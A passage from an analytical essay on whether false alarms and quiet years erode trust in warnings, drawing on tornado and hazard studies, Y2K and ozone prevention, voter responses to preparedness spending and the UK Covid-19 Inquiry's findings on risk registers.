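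Only 347 of almost 21,000 tornadoes killed anyone, and 41 of them accounted for half of all deaths, according to *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, a companion chapter on the same years (Sutter and Simmons, 2010). About 2,000 tornadoes injured someone, so the result for injuries is more reliable. It is about the same size as the result for deaths.

The chapter also reports that tornadoes with 16 to 20 minutes' notice killed 57 per cent more people than tornadoes with no warning. This is probably because the storms that forecasters can detect earliest are also the worst, in ways the adjustments miss, and not because the extra notice was dangerous. Places with many false alarms may likewise differ from other places in ways nobody measured.

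Casualty records also can't show what the victims did. Simmons and Sutter infer from higher casualties that people ignored warnings, and many forecasters believe this too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) quotes one, Spann, who has no doubt that a high false-alarm ratio led to deaths in 2011. Almost 80 per cent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false that year, but that is close to the national average, so the ratio can't explain much by itself.

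### What people did when the warning came

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of 17 counties within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what each household had done. They then compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over three years.

Where the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household had done anything to protect itself were about 18 per cent lower, and the odds that it had taken shelter rather than done nothing were about 39 per cent lower. The 39 per cent reduction would lower a household's chance of sheltering from 60 per cent to about 48 per cent.

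Yet the residents didn't know their county's false alarm ratio. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although the true ratio was above 50 per cent in most of these places. Once the researchers adjusted for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict how often people thought false alarms happened, and that perception did not predict action. False alarms somehow seemed to change people's behaviour without changing their opinion of the warnings.

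In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in four online surveys in 2016. Respondents lived in twelve south-eastern states, where most US tornado deaths occur. Neither their county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of tornado warnings it had received predicted whether they took action. On average, respondents put the ratio at 39 per cent, but the true average for their counties was about 88 per cent.

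People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly *more* likely to have acted, and so were people who thought the alerts were more accurate. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely hold firmer views on both questions and also act more often. When Lim and colleagues asked about the future, 58 per cent said that a false alarm made them more likely to listen to the next warning, while 38 per cent said they would second-guess it. People don't always do what they say they will, so the reports of past action are better evidence.

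Older research on hurricanes also counts against the cry-wolf effect. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied coastal residents after officials had ordered the South Carolina coast to evacuate twice in 1996, for hurricanes Bertha and Fran, which both came ashore in North Carolina. They found little sign that the first unnecessary evacuation kept people at home the second time. Evacuation decisions depend on much besides trust, including the cost of travel, dangerous roads and the fear of looters (Insurance Journal, *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance*, 2015).

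A more recent study from Japan, *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, covers a tropical storm in 2023. Among 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture who had been under a heavy rain warning, those who thought false alarms were common were about as likely to protect themselves as similar residents who did not think so.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the studies that found no effect were probably too small to detect one. Suppose 80 per cent of people shelter from a tornado, and sheltering cuts the risk of death by 90 per cent. If false alarms reduced the share who shelter to 75 per cent, deaths would rise by about 16 per cent, which is within Simmons and Sutter's range. But a survey would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to detect that drop in sheltering reliably, and the Japanese survey had 419 respondents in all.

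This doesn't explain the result of Lim and colleagues, whose surveys were large enough to detect the effect that Trainor and colleagues found. Their published estimates imply that when the false alarm ratio was ten points higher, the odds of taking protective action were between 6 per cent lower and 15 per cent higher. The 18 per cent fall that Trainor and colleagues found is well outside that range, so the two studies conflict.

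I think the likeliest reason is what each survey compared.

Trainor and colleagues had 804 respondents but drew them from 17 counties, so they could compare only 17 false-alarm ratios. The counties were spread over 11 states from Oklahoma to New York, and a county in Kansas differs from the Bronx in many ways besides its warnings. The study's ratio also included the year of the event, so a county that had just had several real tornadoes would have both a lower ratio and residents with better reason to shelter. Lim and colleagues covered many more counties and adjusted for the state, which removes much of the difference between regions.

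Their survey has its own weaknesses, which would tend to hide a real effect. It asked about a past tornado that could have been years earlier, so people may have misremembered what they did. It also defined action loosely, counting responses to a tornado watch as well as a warning, and even collecting supplies. Surveys leave out people who died, whom casualty records include. If a few people in the worst storms ignore warnings, deaths can rise noticeably while the average household behaves much as before.

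The gap between actual and perceived ratios is easier to explain. The average county in the 2016 surveys had about 13 warnings in five years. At a false alarm ratio of 75 per cent, three would have been followed by tornadoes, and at 88 per cent, one or two. To tell these ratios apart, a resident would have to notice a difference of one or two tornadoes in five years, and the Weather Service doesn't tell the public afterwards which warnings were false. People also disagree about what "false alarm" means. In the telephone survey, 41 per cent described it as a reasonable forecast that didn't come true, and 35 per cent as a warning that nobody should have given.

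To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow the same households through a series of true and false warnings and record what they did each time, preferably using phone location data rather than people's memories. They could also compare forecast offices that sharply cut their false alarms after 2011 with offices that didn't.

### False alarms assigned at random

Experiments avoid the differences between counties but are less realistic. In LeClerc and Joslyn's 2015 experiments, volunteers decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. Frequent false alarms lowered their trust in the advice and their compliance with it. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved the volunteers' decisions.

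Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) measured the size of the effect in a larger experiment, reported in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*. They gave 2,000 people in the United Kingdom 500 points, worth £5, in each of ten imaginary seasons. Players lost the points in an extreme season unless they had bought protection. Before each season, they saw a forecast, with a warning if the stated chance of an extreme season was 60 per cent or more, and said how much they would pay for protection.

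For nine seasons, some players had accurate forecasts, and about a quarter of their warnings were false alarms. Others had forecasts that exaggerated the danger, and nearly three-fifths of their warnings were false alarms. When a warning came in the tenth season, players with accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average, and players with exaggerated ones offered 305, which is 8 per cent, or 0.2 standard deviations, less.

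The players should arguably have cut their offers much further. After a warning, the true chance of an extreme season averaged 72.5 per cent with accurate forecasts and 43.5 per cent with exaggerated ones. Someone who knew those figures and considered only the average payoff would have offered about 145 points less for protection with exaggerated forecasts, whereas the players offered 25 less. Nine seasons is a short time to learn this, but the players didn't overreact to false alarms.

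Players whose forecasts had often missed extreme seasons paid more for protection than other players, whether or not they received a warning. Missed disasters seem to make people more careful in general, which matters to an agency that has to choose between missing disasters and raising false alarms.

*False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* also found an effect among drivers. Those who had received only true alerts about approaching emergency vehicles moved over faster at the third alert than those who had received at least one false alert. Two false alarms were no worse than one.

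### Tiring of alerts that are true

Repetition can wear people out even when the alerts are informative. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied how civilians moved after more than 3,000 alerts from a smartphone app. In an earlier version, *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, they reported that people sought shelter quickly at first but responded less over the following months. Neither better sheltering habits nor the reliability of the alerts explained the decline, which was steepest where people had lived longest under a state of emergency.

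The researchers estimate that responding to alerts prevented 35 to 45 per cent of civilian casualties, and that a sustained response would have prevented another 8 to 15 per cent in the later periods. This is probably the best field evidence that warnings become less effective, because it is based on measured movement rather than memory. It is evidence of fatigue, though, rather than of crying wolf in the strict sense.

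A weaker response to a later message can also be harmless. In *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (2025), the first alert cut the number of phones connected in the area by 80 per cent within an hour and a half. Later messages had less effect, but by then most of the people who were going to leave had left.

A dam failure above the small town of Carnation, Washington, comes closer to a wild card. The dam is very unlikely to fail, but if it did, it would send a 30-foot wave through the town. The science magazine Nautilus reports that the dam's siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The first time, in July 2020, residents tried to flee and the road out of town jammed. On later occasions, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody else there. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

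The director of the town's senior centre, however, says the alarms left her staff better prepared because they now understand the evacuation procedure. The first false alarm was in effect an unannounced drill, and it exposed a traffic problem that a siren test at noon on a Wednesday would not have revealed. Sarah DeYoung, a disaster researcher at the University of Delaware, told the magazine that false alarms have made some communities more vigilant and others less so.

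### A warning and a listed possibility

A tornado warning means that a tornado is coming now, so people can see whether it was right once it expires. The average warning in Sutter and Simmons's data lasted 41 minutes. A wild-card entry lists an event that could happen, perhaps with a 1 per cent chance each year, so a year without the event doesn't show that the entry was wrong.

Forecasters to some extent separate identifying a possible hazard from calling for action. Ellis, Corey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tornadoes Without Warning* that a tornado *watch* means conditions could support a tornado, while a *warning* means people should take shelter. In August 2023 a tornado struck Knox County, Tennessee, under a watch but with no warning. An entry in a risk register is somewhat like a watch, except that it doesn't expire.

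Bayes' rule shows how much a quiet decade should change anyone's mind. Suppose an official thinks that the yearly chance of some catastrophe is either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and considers the two equally likely. Ten quiet years have a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent, if the higher figure is right, and 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0 per cent, if the lower one is. The official's belief in the higher figure should therefore fall to

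0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.990) = 0.477.

If an official starts out thinking that an event's yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, ten years without the event should shift the odds only to about 48:52, in favour of the lower figure. The official's average estimate of the yearly chance should fall only from 0.55 to 0.53 per cent. It would take about 243 quiet years to justify 90 per cent confidence in the lower figure, so an official who removes the event from a risk register after ten has reacted far more strongly than the evidence justifies.

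The same arithmetic gives very different answers for other claims. Each row below starts from even odds between two figures that differ by a factor of ten.

| What someone is judging | The two candidate figures | What they observe | Odds afterwards, higher to lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of one listed event | 1% or 0.1% | Ten quiet years | 48 to 52 |
| Yearly chance of one listed event | 10% or 1% | Ten quiet years | 28 to 72 |
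| Share of warnings that come true | 25% or 2.5% | Ten false alarms in a row | 7 to 93 |
| Yearly chance of each of 50 independent events | 1% or 0.1% | Ten years in which none of them happens | 1 to 99 |

Ten false alarms in a row are strong evidence that a warning system is poor, so people have good reason to doubt it. The eight false alarms in Carnation are good evidence that the siren is unreliable, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the dam is safe, because they are not evidence about the dam.

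Quiet years can be evidence against a prediction that a catastrophe is likely within a decade, such as some people make about AI, unless preparations prevented the catastrophe. A long list of unlikely events is also easier to test than any one entry. If none of fifty independent events happened in a decade, that would be strong evidence against giving each a 1 per cent chance per year.

None of these studies tested whether people treat quiet years as false alarms. The players in the seasonal forecast experiment learned too little from strong evidence, but that doesn't show that officials learn too little from weak evidence. A minister who hears about the same solar storm every year may well come to see it as a false alarm, like warnings of tornadoes that never came. The minister may equally just be bored, as the Ukrainian results would suggest, and then explaining the probabilities won't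 help much.

One finding about tornadoes suggests that it helps if people already expect danger. Sutter and Simmons found that a tornado in February killed more than 14 times as many people as an otherwise similar one in July. They suggest that residents don't expect tornadoes in winter and so are less ready to respond to a warning. This is a conjecture, because winter storms may also be more dangerous in ways that the damage scale misses. If it is right, listing a surprise in advance could make people quicker to believe a warning, which is what advocates mean by recognising an event sooner.

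To reduce the risk of confusion, the compilers of a register could state, for example, that an event with a 1 per cent yearly chance has about a 90 per cent chance of not happening in the next ten years. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends similar openness about warnings to reduce scepticism. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiments, stating a probability helped people more than slightly reducing false alarms did.

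## The prevention paradox and the trouble with judging preparation by results

Years without the event are even harder to interpret if somebody has tried to prevent it, because the effort may have worked. This is the popular sense of the prevention paradox.

### Two ideas with one name

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose named the original prevention paradox, which he described in 1981 and discussed again in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). According to Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, a policy can greatly benefit a population but be of only marginal use to any individual. Suppose a disease would kill one child in 1,000, and a country gives a million children a vaccine that always works. The vaccine saves 1,000 lives, but 999 of every 1,000 children would have survived without it.

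Vaccination also illustrates the popular version, in which successful prevention makes the threat look exaggerated. Once a vaccine has made a disease rare, parents who have never seen a case may wrongly decide that it was never dangerous. The families in Rose's version, by contrast, are right that their own child probably gained nothing. The popular version also takes effect later, reducing support for a measure that has worked, while Rose's can put people off a measure before it starts.

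### What a quiet outcome can show

A quiet outcome may mean that the threat wasn't real, or that it was real and the preparation worked. The table below uses invented numbers. It starts from even odds between these explanations and assumes that, if the threat was real, a prepared country had a 90 per cent chance of escaping trouble and an unprepared one had a 10 per cent chance.

| What someone observes | Chance of this if the threat was unreal | Chance of this if the threat was real | Odds afterwards, unreal to real |
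|---|---|---|---|
| A prepared country has no trouble | 100% | 90% | 53 to 47 |
| An unprepared country has no trouble | 100% | 10% | 91 to 9 |
| An unprepared country has no trouble, but other countries' work gave it a 50% chance of escaping | 100% | 50% | 67 to 33 |

We can learn almost nothing about whether preparation worked from the prepared country's experience, however much it spent. We can learn much more from places that prepared less, unless they benefited from work done elsewhere.

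Near misses, in which a threat appears without doing its full damage, also help people judge preparation. Engineers can sometimes create one on purpose by letting a fault happen under supervision. Researchers can also model what would have happened without the preparation, though the estimate is only as good as the model's assumptions.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so in 2000 they might behave as if it were 1900. People feared that power, banking and transport would all fail at once. Organisations around the world may have spent as much as $500 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong.

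Y2K was not a typical wild card, since everyone knew the date. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury said at the time that this gave firms a chance to plan alternatives. But it is a rare case in which governments spent enormous sums on a named threat and some countries did much less than others.

Quiggin (2005), an economist, argues in *The Y2K scare* that organisations wasted most of the money they spent preparing for the millennium bug. He points to Italy, where the official body for the problem first met in February 1999 and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. A semi-official British body advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but nothing serious happened in either country. Small businesses and schools that had not made repairs also had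 few problems. Quiggin thinks organisations should have repaired their critical systems and otherwise waited to "fix on failure".

Quiggin adds that the evidence was available by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures to occur during 1999, as computers began to handle later dates. Nobody reported a critical failure that year, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. The lack of failures is good evidence against a wave of disasters, but weaker evidence against a few. If ten serious failures had been coming, each with a 35 per cent chance of striking in 1999, the chance of seeing none that year would have been about 1 per cent. If only three had been coming, it would have been 27 per cent. Many companies had also aimed to finish their repairs by the end of 1998, so the quiet of 1999, like that of 2000, could mean either that the repairs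 worked or that there was little danger to begin with.

The people who did the repairs see it differently. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes thousands of errors that engineers found and corrected. Martyn Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the problem, so he knows the repairs well and also has a reputation to defend. (Quiggin had publicly predicted a non-event, so he has one too.)

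Thomas's best evidence comes from tests in which engineers set clocks forward. At a Swedish nuclear plant in 1998, the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. At a Chrysler factory in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from getting in or out. These deliberate near misses show that the fault was real, whatever happened in Italy.

Tests also showed that date-related failures were rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date-related problems in about three. According to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), forecasters had expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into equipment to fail, but tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent. The forecast was at least 2,000 times too high. This supports Quiggin much more strongly than the quiet new year does, because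 it doesn't depend on what anyone had repaired. The committee still judged that the roughly $100 billion spent in the United States was justified, given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999.

Thomas quotes figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, which divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines as a rough guide to how many computers it had. In 1999 the United States spent about $195 a line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Italy therefore still spent about half as much as the United States that year, and it concentrated on critical systems. The gap over the whole period was probably wider, because the United States had started years earlier. Italy's experience suggests that much of the extra American spending was unnecessary, but it is weak evidence about whether the basic repairs were.

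Thomas also argues that the work of early starters rescued late ones. By the time the late starters began, suppliers had corrected their products, and automatic tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few pennies. Quiggin replies that this can't be right if, as the official account held, people had to check vast numbers of individual devices. If it is right, he asks, why didn't Australia wait too? Both arguments have some force. Others can copy a software repair for almost nothing, but they still have to inspect their own lifts. Australia could have waited for other people's tools, but someone had to develop them first.

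Waiting to fix faults also works only when someone notices them. From January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, including some who should have been told that they were at high risk. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

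Twenty-five years on, Quiggin still says in *Y2K* that sceptics like him were right, while the repairers still think they succeeded. But in replies to programmers below the article, he accepts that the work on critical systems in large organisations succeeded. He objects to the rest, such as the work of a government body that produced reports and had to ask whether its microwave ovens were compliant. He had wanted that body to put more of its effort into general risk management.

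It seems fairest to conclude that the bug was real and that repairing critical systems was worthwhile, but that checking everything was not. Nobody can say how much of the money was well spent, because neither Australia nor the United States seriously estimated the costs and benefits afterwards. The work may also have had wider benefits. The Senate committee reports that many states and towns updated their disaster plans, and that emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty at once, but it didn't measure whether they handled later disasters any better.

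### The ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which led countries to phase out the gases.

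No country can serve as a comparison, because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere wherever people release them. The ozone hole was a near miss of a sort. It proved that the danger was real, but it also surprised scientists, who had expected gradual thinning rather than a sudden seasonal collapse over one continent. Researchers had named the threat in 1974 without knowing what form it would take.

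In 2009, a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a "world avoided" in which production of ozone-destroying gases kept growing by 3 per cent a year. The simulated world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. By about 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

This is far better evidence than anyone has for the year 2000 problem. Scientists can check the model's chemistry in the laboratory and against the ozone hole that did form, so the model does not depend on the mild outcome it is meant to explain. Its assumptions about human behaviour are weaker. It assumes that production grows by 3 per cent a year, which multiplies it more than tenfold in 80 years, but people would probably have cut back long before two-thirds of the ozone had gone. The 2065 figure therefore compares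 the treaty with a world in which nobody ever reacted. The 2020 figure depends less on that assumption.

Most wild cards on a risk register are more like the computer bug than the ozone layer, because there is no well-tested theory of how a week-long power failure would spread through an economy, or of what a rival government would do in a crisis. A model of what would have happened without preparation would therefore depend mainly on the modellers' guesses.

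### What voters reward

Even officials who are sure that prevention works must justify its cost to people who will never see the disaster it averts. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied whether American voters give officials any credit for prevention. They compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties, adjusting for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

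Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, and the researchers estimate that it gained one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending made no detectable difference, even for projects that an administration began and finished within one term. The federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

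That looks like a bad bargain for the public. Healy and Malhotra found that 1 per cent more preparedness spending over two presidential terms led to about 0.105 per cent less damage in the next term. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so about $6.7 million in extra spending saved about $49.4 million, or about $7.37 per dollar, in a single term. Including savings in later terms, adjusted for interest and for projects wearing out, brought the total to about $15 per dollar.

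The $15 is an average, and the next project would probably save less if governments had already chosen the most urgent ones. The study's margin of error implies a range around that average from about $3 to about $27.

Much of the money paid for physical protection such as flood control, which is more awkward for advocates of planning. When the researchers separated out spending meant to improve the response, such as training and contingency planning, they found no detectable effect on damage. That estimate was too rough to rule out a worthwhile benefit, and the damage figures cover property and crops, not lives. Still, the $15 is evidence for building levees against familiar floods and can't be quoted as the return on writing a plan for a wild card.

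Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters ignore preparedness, including the popular version of the prevention paradox, in which nobody can observe the damage that would otherwise have happened. But their tests give more support to another explanation. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and gave no detectable credit for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending also pays for shared benefits, so the result fits Rose's version of the paradox at least as well. A levee may be excellent value for a county while doing little for any one household.

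Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent would prioritise prevention over relief and 20 per cent would do the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The researchers found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness, of which voters passed nine (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of similar referendums in general.

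The two studies are compatible if voters value prevention but seldom hear about it. The survey told people what each governor had done, which real campaigns rarely do. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for disaster projects that involved local businesses and residents. Healy and Malhotra report that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere in 2000, relative to 1996. Other differences between the counties could explain the gain, but it is weak evidence that visible preparation can win votes.

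### The incentive to act on a listed event

An official who funds preparation for an event with a 1 per cent yearly chance has about a 4 per cent chance of seeing it during a four-year term. In the other 96 per cent, voters see the spending but no event, whether or not the preparation was useful. If the preparation is good enough to prevent the event, they may see no event in the remaining 4 per cent either. Adding the event to a register doesn't change any of this.

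The year 2000 problem had the opposite incentives. Quiggin points out that anyone who argued for waiting would gain little if the advice was right and would take the blame if something failed, while nobody suffered for overspending. American companies also feared lawsuits, and Thomas reports that by 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they needed to be able to prove their critical systems would work. Everyone knew the date of the danger, and particular people would have had to answer for a failure. Nobody knows when a solar storm might come, and a minister who ignored the risk would probably have left office by then.

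Naming an event in advance can expose officials to more blame if it happens, because they can't claim that nobody foresaw something on the official list. Quiggin warns that fear of blame can make organisations either overspend on defensive measures or deliberately obscure their decisions. An official who wants to keep decisions obscure would prefer to leave the event off the register. If it is listed anyway, the easiest way for the official to avoid blame is to commission a plan, whether or not anybody ever practises it.

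## Disasters that were on an official list beforehand

When a listed event happens, investigators can compare the entry with what officials had done about it. The comparison is unusually full for Britain because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, could compel governments to hand over classified risk assessments and could question the people responsible for them. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, correctly concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had also not finished preparing for the one they expected.

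### Two entries for infectious disease

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, British officials ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, received a note about it with his first briefing. A senior official put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent in any year, because there had been three in the 20th century. The official put the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths.

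The 3 per cent is the yearly chance of any influenza pandemic, while the 750,000 deaths are the worst case. Of the three pandemics, only the one that began in 1918 came anywhere near that toll. By Taleb's rule of thumb, a century of records is just long enough to estimate the frequency of an event that happens every 33 years, but far too short for the rarer and deadlier kind. A minister who read the note quickly could have thought there was a 3 per cent chance each year of 750,000 deaths.

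Officials had only one other scenario for human infectious disease, which covered every emerging disease except influenza.

| Year of assessment | Pandemic influenza, deaths | Other emerging disease, deaths | Other emerging disease, people harmed but not killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

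Covid-19 came under the second heading. It killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, about a thousand times the number of deaths given in the 2019 entry.

The health department took its figures from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, which led to one confirmed infection in Britain and no deaths. An expert committee had advised that another outbreak on that scale was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. Officials kept the figures and planned as if a larger outbreak could not happen. Assigning a small number to a risk that the committee could not estimate was probably worse than leaving it in a category called "other".

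The threshold for the 2014 and 2016 assessments was a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in five years. A pandemic caused by a new coronavirus would surely have met this threshold, because two new coronaviruses, SARS and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), had appeared since 2002. Officials, whose slogan was "ready for flu, ready for anything", left it out because they assumed that influenza could represent all pandemics.

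Influenza does represent other respiratory pandemics in some ways, since they all fill hospitals and mortuaries and use up masks. But influenza usually spreads between people so quickly that tracing contacts does little to stop it, and the UK's 2011 pandemic strategy assumed that nobody could contain a new virus once it had emerged. Someone planning only for influenza therefore has little reason to build a system for tracing and isolating people.

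The two scenarios also rested on opposite assumptions about the government's response. The influenza figure excluded the effect of countermeasures, while the 2019 figure for other diseases was based on the assumption that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. But Public Health England, the agency responsible, was equipped to trace only a few hundred people. Because the expected toll was small, nobody saw a need to expand tracing to the scale required to contain a serious outbreak.

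British officials had planned for a large epidemic that nobody could stop and a small one that contact tracers would stop, but not for a large one that they might be able to slow down. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) calls a system of testing, tracing and isolation one of the first lines of defence, and notes that Britain had no such system that it could scale up rapidly.

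For the second entry, officials repeatedly wrote in the assessments between 2008 and 2019 that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan and never received it, and she isn't satisfied that it ever existed. The Inquiry did receive an interim SARS plan that a public health agency had written for itself in 2003, and an interim MERS plan from 2014 that Public Health England had marked as internal. The claim of a national plan went unchallenged for eleven years, so an official who feared blame didn't even need to commission one.

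### An unfinished plan for the expected pandemic

The UK's 2011 strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those would die without effective treatment. With the 2020 population of 67 million, that makes about 837,500 deaths. The strategy's stated aim was to cope with between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. Officials called the country well prepared, and it scored well in an international ranking, but in both cases this meant that it could manage deaths on this scale, not that it could prevent them.

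Hancock told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a much bigger error than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had been in charge of the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic and had reason to blame a doctrine he inherited. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed that it was a failure, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, partly agreed but said it was still sensible to have a plan for when everything else failed. The government had not updated the strategy since 2011 and all but abandoned it early in 2020.

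Britain's preparations were weak even for influenza, the kind of pandemic they were designed for. In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency planning groups and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. It led to 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic.

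Cygnus had exposed missing capabilities in time to fix them. When a committee of ministers met in February 2017 to discuss pandemic influenza, nobody referred to Cygnus's main conclusion. Officials set up a board to do the work and gave it until early 2018. The board missed that deadline and then did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete, including work on social care.

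One cause was Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work in all four nations. Hallett points out that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Although Yellowhammer planned for a named event that did not happen, it seems to have helped with Covid-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, increased its stocks of critical medicines and learned more about essential supply chains. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, said this had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic. Nobody has measured the benefit, and Dowden had an interest in finding one, but it looks real.

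Influenza was at the top of the list, and its entry had an owner, a strategy and a large exercise, so list fatigue can't easily explain why the work stopped. If the government still left most of the known gaps unfixed, adding a coronavirus pandemic to the assessments might have produced only another unfinished programme. It might also have led someone to ask how to trace thousands of contacts, which the influenza entry never did. The Inquiry's evidence can't show which would have happened.

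### Vague entries in Wales and Northern Ireland

Making the entries on a risk register more general does not necessarily improve preparedness. The Welsh Government relied on the UK-wide assessment of civil emergencies, but it also kept a register of risks to its own work. In 2014 that register gave pandemic influenza as one of five examples of the hazards facing Wales. By 2019 it no longer mentioned a pandemic, and a single "disruption event" covered every kind of emergency. The register's scores suggested that the government thought it had become better at limiting the damage from a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, later the government's most senior official, told the Inquiry that the entries were too general and had probably given false reassurance.

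A term as broad as "disruption event" gives nobody a reason to count beds or train contact tracers. The Welsh entry had dropped the named event without naming a required capability instead, so it wasn't capability-based planning either.

In Northern Ireland, the health department's risk register for 2018–19 included a warning that the health and care sector might be unable to respond to any emergency because of inadequate planning. The warning was vague but accurate, and the department did too little about it, which witnesses blamed on a lack of resources. Northern Ireland also had no Executive from 2017 to 2020, so there were no ministers to press for action. In November 2019 an official in the central civil contingencies branch wrote in an internal email that years of underinvestment had left the branch "not fit for purpose".

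Neither the specific entries nor the vague ones brought enough money or staff, so these cases don't show that specific entries work better. The influenza entry did lead to some finished work, including a draft emergency bill and part of the planning for excess deaths. There is little sign that the Welsh and Northern Irish entries led to anything.

### Whether more scenarios were affordable

Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that compiled the assessments, from 2016 to 2020. She told the Inquiry that it was not reasonable to anticipate and plan for everything. The system used risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country would need, and officials would then adapt them to whatever happened. Planning for several kinds of pandemic would have taken too many resources, and her secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity".

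The record supports Hammond's point that capacity was limited. At least 32 emergencies since 2009 had made the Cabinet Office set other work aside. But limited capacity is a much better reason to avoid writing several complete plans than to avoid imagining several outbreaks. An official could have sketched a second pandemic, deadlier than influenza but slower to spread, in a few days, and the sketch would have shown that the planned capabilities did not include mass testing or tracing. Hammond's system depended on identifying the right capabilities, and planners who considered only influenza could not do that.

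In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*. Hallett reports that the engineers advised the government to write a range of scenarios for each risk and, when setting priorities, to give more weight to impact and the country's readiness than to likelihood, which is often hard to assess with confidence. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, similarly told the Inquiry that a very unlikely event with huge effects will still have those effects if it happens.

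Letwin's argument is incomplete, because almost any catastrophe would qualify for funding if likelihood were ignored. The engineers' more careful version also favours general preparation, because specific plans help mainly when planners can identify the likelier events. Christopher Wormald, the health department's top official, reached much the same conclusion, telling the Inquiry that the department had been "overreliant on plans, period".

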